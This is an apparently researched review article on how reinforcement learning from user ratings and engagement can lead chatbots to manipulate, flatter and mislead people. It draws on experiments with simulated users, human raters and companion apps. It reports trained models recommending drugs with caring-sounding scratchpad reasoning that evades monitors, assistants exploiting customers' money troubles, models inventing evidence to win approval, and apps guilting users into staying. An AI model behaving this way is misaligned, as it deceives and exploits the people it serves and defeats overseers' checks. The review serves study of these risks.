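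Developers can also read a model's reasoning. In the preprint of *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a therapy model trained on simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable. They asked it to write out its goals on a private scratchpad before replying, and to keep asking itself why it had them. The model had never used a scratchpad in training.

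The model nearly always defended the harmful reply in its reasoning as good for the user. To make the reply as hard as possible to defend, the researchers invented a man who had never taken methamphetamine and was wary of drugs. They added to the notes about him that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him painfully, and they included the traits of a gameable user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, sometimes on the grounds that the doctors were wrong. In another attempt, it misread the notes and reasoned that he would die if he didn't take the drug.

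The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. Training rewarded only the replies, but the reasoning changed to support them. The scratchpad sometimes contained a plan to mislead users for their supposed good. In rare cases it included exploiting someone's vulnerability, with no justification. A monitor that searched only for openly malicious plans would miss most of the harmful replies, because the reasoning behind them looked caring.

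The scratchpad is uncertain evidence of what causes the behavior. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at a reply. They also used what they call a "very extreme" instruction, because milder ones produced only vague remarks about helping the user. Repeatedly asking a model for its deepest motives may lead it to invent some. The scratchpad could also change the model's behavior. In the booking setting, the trained model no longer invented confirmations when it had a scratchpad, though it still didn't mention the error.

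### Objections to the experiments

Williams and colleagues told some of the simulated users to reward support for harmful plans. They argue that even with these instructions, the chatbot wasn't guaranteed to learn to give that support. The original model's safety training opposed the highest-rated replies, and the model could discover such replies only by happening to write something a little closer to them. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of training, but it doesn't show how many real people would reward such support.

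On that point, the researchers rely on the 2% result. If a small minority is enough, their findings matter as long as some real users reward bad replies, and there are several reasons to think some do. People like having their opinions confirmed, rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few might deliberately reward harmful replies. But the simulated minority was unusually easy to train on, because its members rated consistently and their notes identified them. Real users in distress may rarely press thumbs-up, and many who like harmful support in one conversation may reject it in the next.

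The experiments involved no real users. Releasing a model repeatedly and collecting new ratings each time would have been expensive, and it would be hard to justify exposing people with addictions to a chatbot that might encourage their addictions. The researchers point to a study from the same year in which training on feedback made a model better at misleading human raters. They argue that users should be easier to game than paid raters, because the chatbot knows more about them. The study supports the idea that real people's judgments can be gamed, but it was about whether answers were correct and didn't involve vulnerable users.

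While writing the paper, Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen. Another man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot whose messages the researchers found similar to those of their own models. They suggest that training for engagement could have caused the chatbots' behavior. But companion chatbots may attract people who are already in distress, and weak safety training could produce the same messages.

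The researchers call the advice setting somewhat unrealistic, because harmful actions in it consistently lead to better ratings later. A real person who skips medication might feel ill, or become frightened and blame the chatbot. The researchers answer that a model might learn to predict who will enjoy the harmful action, at least at first, and encourage only those people. That is plausible for smoking or gambling, where the pleasure comes before the damage, but they didn't test it, and it would depend on how predictable people's experiences are. This limitation weakens the evidence for shaping in particular, because the advice setting is the paper's clearest case of a reply changing later feedback.

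*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports one part of the argument, that chat models can use a person's disclosed vulnerability against them. The researchers tested 15 models as customer assistants for invented companies and gave each one hidden instructions to promote the option it wouldn't normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and the assistant used her tight budget as a reason to take the voucher. The study isn't a replication, because the models got their goals from instructions and not from training on ratings.

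Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. In the nine models with downloadable weights, an openly stated goal increased this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more with anxious customers than with calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. But the models did not target every weakness. They exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

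The study's results also suggest that filters miss subtle steering because exploitative replies are hard to recognize. Language models without special training for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on labeled examples reached 79% from the reply alone, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training. A developer who uses such a detector as a filter would need examples of the vulnerabilities that matter, including any that a model trained on ratings learns to exploit before the developer knows about them.

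The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term strategies. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that harm wasn't significantly higher than with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve. But the same result could also occur if slow strategies earned little extra reward from these users. Testing which explanation is right would require a more stable training method.

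## Training on whole conversations and on audience choices

In the 2024 experiments, training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer conversations lead to more manipulation. Newer methods can train on conversations of this length. In *MIMESIS*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained an assistant on conversations of up to 16 turns with a simulated user.

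The researchers first built the simulated user by training a language model on 21.2 million examples of what people said next in conversations, then on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported their thoughts. Further reinforcement learning taught it 13 habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned. Ordinary chat models are too cooperative for this role. On one set of customer-service tasks, the same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82% to 84% when leading chat models played the customer.

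The researchers then froze the simulated user, so that training changed only the assistant.

### How an early reply gets credit

The training method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The assistant has several separate conversations about the same task. Phan and colleagues used eight.
2. The task's environment gives rewards for progress or success.
3. The training system compares each conversation's score with the group's average.
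4. An update makes replies with positive credit more likely and replies with negative credit less likely.

In the simplest version, every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, (R − μ)/σ, where R is the conversation's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Phan and colleagues used a variant from Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, which credits each reply with the rewards that follow it:

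G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, and credit = (G_t − μ)/σ.

Here r_t is the reward at turn t, and γ is the discount factor. Phan and colleagues set γ to 0.8. The conversation's score is G₁, the discounted total of the rewards from the first turn onwards.

Suppose a travel assistant earns 1 point if the user books a suitable flight. In one conversation, it opens by falsely claiming that fares will jump within the hour. The user gets anxious, answers a question about dates and accepts the flight offered in the third reply. In the other conversation, the assistant opens honestly and asks the same question, but the user decides to think it over. If these are the only two conversations in the group, the replies get the following credit.

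| Reply | Successful conversation, equal credit | Successful conversation, discounted credit | Failed conversation, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | +1 | +1.00 | −1 |
| Question about dates | +1 | +1.50 | −1 |
| Offer | +1 | +2.13 | −1 |

The update makes the false claim more likely and the honest opening less likely. The calculation does not identify why the user accepted, so the update reinforces the claim along with everything else the assistant wrote in that conversation.

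Two conversations are weak evidence because the user might have booked anyway, but chance differences average out over many groups. If false openings lead to a booking 60% of the time and honest ones 50% of the time, false openings will get more credit on average. Training can therefore favor a message that works by changing the user, even if the model has no plan to change anyone.

Discounting doesn't remove this effect, because the opening's credit still depends on the score of the whole conversation. Discounting also rewards the assistant for hurrying the user along, since a booking at the third reply gives the conversation a score of 0.64, while one at the fifth gives it only 0.41.

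### What the reward measures

Many of the tasks in both papers have results that a program can check. In one task, the assistant must work out a hidden rule that the user applies to numbers, and a wrong answer is still marked wrong if the assistant flatters the user. If the reward were the user's satisfaction instead, a user who had been charmed into accepting a wrong answer could still give it full marks.

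Checking the result doesn't always remove the incentive to influence the user, because the assistant may need the user's cooperation. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, a customer who values his privacy wants to exchange a desk lamp. The real person playing him asked why the assistant needed his name and ZIP code, then gave them, but the simulated customer kept refusing. An assistant that could wear down customers like the simulated one would complete more exchanges.

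One training environment, PersuadeGym, directly rewards an assistant for changing the user's mind. The simulated user starts with a position on some claim and reports a stance after each message, on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The reward measures how far that stance moves, so an assistant that doesn't change the user's opinion gets no reward.

Phan and colleagues also added a coach, a model that reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then writes advice on how the assistant could have done better. In one example, the assistant was supposed to argue against making companies disclose climate information, but it had only reinforced the user's support for disclosure. The coach suggested agreeing that transparency was valuable, then asking whether it required a law. The assistant never sees these notes during a conversation, but training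 on them makes it more likely to give the replies they recommend.

Phan and colleagues tested the assistant on nine simulated users that it hadn't trained with. After training with the coach, it scored higher on persuasion than the original model with five of them and lower with three. The ninth, played by Claude Opus 5, refused the role, so every assistant scored zero with it. Arguments that persuade one simulated user may fail on another, and the researchers did not test the assistant on people.

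They acknowledge that task rewards can favor manipulation and that they did not assess effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. *UserRL* evaluates its assistants on whether they complete tasks and make correct choices, which wouldn't reveal manipulation either. Outside the persuasion task, the argument that this kind of training creates an incentive to influence users is based on the training objective rather than on observed behavior.

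### Rewards for keeping the user talking

A developer can also reward the chatbot when the user wants to continue. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, did this with a simulated user that can leave. They trained it on conversations between players of a popular online game and its chatbot characters, drawn from a collection of 3.4 million. It begins every message with a marker for continuing or leaving. If P is the probability it gives to leaving, the chatbot's reward for its last reply is

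r = 1 − min(2αP, 1).

At first α is 1, so the conversation ends when P reaches 50%. The researchers raise α during training to make the user harder to keep in the conversation. After 100 steps α is 1.2, so the conversation ends when P reaches about 42%.

Ordinary GRPO judged each reply by its immediate reward, so Peng and colleagues added a way to look ahead. For each of eight candidate replies, the system simulates a branching set of possible continuations. These run for about five more exchanges early in a conversation and fewer later on. The reply's score is then

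r′ = 0.3r + 0.7r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward at the ends of the branches. More than two-thirds of the score thus depends on whether the user will still want to talk later.

This can reward manipulation, as the example of the chatbot that made its user anxious shows. Suppose the ratings in that example measured the user's willingness to stay. The honest reply, with 0.4 now and 0.6 later, would score 0.54, while the manipulative one, with 0.3 now and 0.9 later, would score 0.72.

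Training with lookahead can also favor better replies. In the paper's main example, a player says they wish the world would blow up tomorrow. The chatbot trained with ordinary GRPO jokes about watching the fireworks together, while the one trained with lookahead asks what happened. The joke has a lower immediate risk of the player leaving (0.14, against 0.22 for the question). But the chatbot that joked later claims to have written down the player's office address and can't produce it. The player leaves after its fifth reply, while the conversation with the other chatbot continues.

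With simulated players, the new method lengthened the average conversation from 3.91 to 5.23 exchanges. Five experts then talked to the chatbots without knowing which was which. Their conversations averaged 4.95 exchanges with the new chatbot and 4.53 with a version trained only on example dialogues, but they rated the two about equally engaging, at 2.77 out of 4 for the new one and 2.79 for the other. The new chatbot may have learned to keep people talking without engaging them more, but five raters are too few to tell.

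The researchers instructed the chatbot to avoid "meaningless retention tactics", such as asking the user to wait. They also had experts play hostile users and users who talked about suicide, and the chatbot handled both well. They did not test whether it manipulated people into continuing the conversation, so here too the incentive to do so is inferred from the reward.

This reward is the same whether a user leaves because their problem is solved or because they are bored. Discounted task rewards instead favor finishing quickly. A companion chatbot may have no task to finish, which makes continued conversation an attractive measure. Meta has used engagement to compare versions of its social chatbot.

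### Messages chosen by an audience

Unlike these papers on longer conversations, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked whether training made messages more misleading. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

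For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items in each field and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of the audience's choices minus 50%, in percentage points. "Misleading" means product misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two fields.

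| Field | Model | Gain | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The misleading details could be small. One product description didn't say what a watch case was made of, and the trained model said the case was silicone. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged harmful behavior became more common too, but stayed below 2%.

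El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's Bargain", after an essay about destructive competition. Their most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The rise is substantial, but more than 95% of the posts still had no detected disinformation. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so greater popularity doesn't always come with more disinformation.

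The evidence is weaker for sales. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate of misrepresentation in Llama's pitches before and after training. Those pitches were the only messages that El and Zou tested on real people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The trained model's pitches were more appealing to real people as well as simulated customers, but the test provides little evidence that people were rewarding false claims.

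Results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, training still made the messages more popular, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But on average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The simulated audiences couldn't look anything up. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts, which might reduce the effect.

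These experiments are evidence of catering, because each audience member chooses once and never returns. A false detail can still mislead a reader into choosing the text that contains it, much as the false booking confirmations won good ratings.

### Whether a frozen simulated user can be shaped

A frozen simulated user responds by fixed rules, but its responses still depend on what has been said. For example, PersuadeGym's simulated users can report a new stance after every message. Peng and colleagues also show their simulated user its earlier leaving scores, so growing impatience can carry over from one exchange to the next. In the formal model's terms, the person's cognitive state can change during a conversation, while the probabilities that govern those changes stay fixed. Training can therefore find and reinforce replies that shape the simulated user.

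The changes to the simulated user don't carry over to the next conversation, so this training can't reward a chatbot for building dependence over months. The chatbot may also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator. For example, a phrase that makes the simulated user less likely to leave might have no effect on a person.

Shaping someone deliberately over months would also require keeping track of what they want. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. A user's preferences sometimes change after a life event, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. For example, one user likes philosophical discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually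 fits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. But the models also had specific trouble with unstated changes. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

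The assistant doesn't cause the changes in this test, so the test measures tracking, not shaping. Poor tracking would make it harder for a model to plan gradual changes in a user, but it protects less against influence learned from rewards. Training could reinforce the travel assistant's false claim even if the assistant didn't understand the anxiety that the claim caused its user.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that they thought a planned experience might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the experiences that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A simulated user that starts afresh with every conversation can't reproduce such changes, whether a new job or a chatbot causes them.

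## Experiments on what people reward and what misleads them

The incentive to mislead or influence users matters in practice only if real people, not just simulated ones, give better feedback afterwards. Several experiments with human participants are relevant to this question, though most lasted a single session.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small models to win approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

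In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. The researchers trained the model using two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

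In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests for it. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
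|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators had two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time, and the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than that.

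The question-answering model invented evidence before training too, but did so more convincingly afterwards. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. These replies won approval the same way the false booking confirmations did in the simulations. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone's preferences changed.

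In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training in that earlier paper. The reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The training code also cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of examples the model itself lacked the information it needed. The model therefore had little to gain except by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

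Wen explained that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy now increased together. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

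They didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems, and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense programs.

This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the finding is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would try to give the model and the reward model enough information. It may be more relevant when neither the chatbot nor the user can check a claim, such as when a user asks about an unexplained symptom and rates the answer straight away. Chandna and colleagues question how much training on annotators' judgments leads models to mislead people, but they don't dispute that training on users' feedback has led released products to do so.

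### Flattery that people rate highly

People may also reward a chatbot for taking their side on questions that have no factual answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots affirm users' actions and self-image. They began with 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, eleven widely used models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

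They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either took their side or did not. The flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

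The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were with the flattering replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
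| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, the flattering model made people about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends and about 13% more inclined to return to it. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

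In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated it lower, but its flattery affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

This is the closest test so far of whether a chatbot can change people and earn better ratings in the same conversation. It doesn't show that the ratings rose because the people had changed. They may simply have enjoyed the agreement, which would be catering, and become more stubborn as a side effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both groups an identical reply on a new subject and comparing their ratings. If the flattered group rated it higher, the earlier flattery would have changed how they rate.

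If a developer trained on immediate ratings, the side effect would be enough to cause harm. Training would favor flattering replies because people like them, and those replies would still make readers less willing to apologize. If every top-rated policy had this effect, the objective would create an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broad sense.

The size of the change in people is less certain than the table suggests. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may come from the critical replies making people harder on themselves. In the live chat, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same paper that they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts partly because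 people's views of these can shift. Firmer opinions might move less. The main outcomes were also intentions that participants stated after one conversation, and people who say they would return to a chatbot don't always do so.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a difference of half a point in rated quality could make a trained model much more flattering. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a slight preference for agreement in people's comparisons can grow during training.

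Their analysis assumes that training raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The best policy under that objective is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π_base is the model before this training, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly training favors high reward. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

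Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over the replies that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

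Suppose annotators prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, and all replies of the same kind get the same reward. Under the standard model of how rewards relate to choices, the reward for an agreeing reply is then higher than the reward for a correcting one by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the original model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model behaves as follows.

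| Strength of training, β | Probability of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Slightly biased annotators can thus produce a model that nearly always agrees. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7% at β = 10, because training would have so few agreeing replies to reinforce.

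Real replies of the same kind get different rewards, so the prediction also depends on how heavily the model is trained. With light training, the direction of change depends on which kind has the higher average reward. As training gets heavier, the highest-scoring replies mostly determine m₁ and m₀, so a few very high-scoring flattering replies can raise agreement even if most flattering replies score poorly.

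Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies written to agree scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and those written to be accurate scored higher for the rest.

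The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more replies to choose from, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and less often on the others. The model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

The test supports the predicted direction, but it has weaknesses. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies, so the two were likely to match. The instruction to agree may also have made the replies warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style higher. The reward models were small compared with commercial systems, and the theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization.

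One remedy based on the formula is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), which in the 55% example is about 0.2 at any strength of training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

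They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own prompts, as users do, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief will tend to reward replies that agree with it. If they are right, training on ratings from users instead of annotators would make models more sycophantic, even with the same reward model and training method.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

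Flattery earns good ratings, but training on engagement rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, whatever ratings they give it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

The researchers first had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

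The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell as instructed, and received either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a brief exchange with an invented app and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using it.

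| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
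| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages. The longest stay was about six times the neutral one and still under two minutes. In a sample of participants who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

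Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent short, irritated replies. Among people who wrote back after their companion "grabbed" them, about a third reacted negatively. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, the tactic worked by making people curious instead. In another experiment with 1,160 people, this hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and did not change enjoyment, whether the earlier chat had lasted 5 or 15 minutes.

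These results are closer to the example of the invented chatbot that unsettled its user than the flattery experiments are, because the feeling a message causes changes what people do next. A reward for continued conversation would favor the curiosity hook most. If the reward also counted later visits, it would penalize the pleading and the grabbing, provided people acted on their stated intentions. It would not penalize the hook, because the hook made people no more inclined to quit.

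The study doesn't show why the apps sent these messages. A developer might have trained the model on engagement or written instructions to discourage people from leaving, but a model can also learn clingy farewells from romantic fiction. The audit tested the apps with a simulated user over four exchanges, and real users with months of history might get different replies.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives another reason to doubt that the crudest tactics work best. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim and had it discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with participants in Britain, the United States and India. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. In the policy discussions, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so and in 8.8% when given only the aim. Both versions of the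 model changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs. Training that rewarded changes of opinion might therefore favor ordinary one-sided argument over emotional pressure, which would make the influence harder to spot.

### Following the same people through training

No study cited here follows the same raters through repeated rounds of training. Wen and colleagues trained their models before the evaluators saw them and never trained on the evaluators' judgments. Cheng and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues measured how people reacted to fixed styles of reply. Shapira and colleagues modeled how training on ratings changes a model, but assumed that the raters' preferences stay the same.

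An experiment could randomly assign people to two chatbots, retrain one of them on its users' ratings every few weeks, and leave the other unchanged. At each stage, both groups would rate the same set of standard replies. If the retrained chatbot's ratings rose while the two groups still rated the standard replies alike, the chatbot would probably have learned to cater to its users. If its users also came to rate flattering standard replies higher than the other group did, the chatbot would have changed how they rate.

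Even that second result wouldn't prove that training had rewarded the change, which could still be a side effect. The researchers would need a third chatbot, trained on ratings of the same conversations by people who had never used it. If the chatbot trained on its own users' ratings changed people more, that would suggest that letting users rate their own conversations adds to the influence. The experiment would have to run for months, and the researchers would need to stop it if it began to harm participants.

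## What thumbs-up ratings from a deployed assistant show

In laboratory experiments, people rated flattering replies highly, but they knew they were in a study. Ratings of a released chatbot come from users who brought it their own problems and chose to give feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed such ratings for Claude. Two of the four researchers were employed by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

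### Measuring the potential for harm

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone who is having trouble with their partner asks Claude whether the partner is manipulative. Claude's reply could lead to any of the three:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms the suspicion after hearing only one side.
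- **Value judgment distortion:** Claude tells the user to put protecting themselves ahead of talking to their partner, though the user cares more about talking.
- **Action distortion:** Claude writes a confrontational message, and the user sends it unchanged.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly valued or did next, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk but does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

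If Claude endorses a conspiracy theory that a user already believed, the conversation has disempowerment potential even if the user doesn't change at all. The measure therefore covers both catering to users and shaping them. Unlike influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense, it doesn't cover good teaching.

The first data set contains 1,499,397 conversations, chosen at random from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential, for example, includes confirming a delusion or presenting made-up information as fact. The approximate rates below come from the summary Anthropic published with the paper.

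| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 0.076% of conversations were rated severe for reality distortion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk varied by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

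The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call actualized disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, telling Claude, for instance, that it had opened their eyes. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

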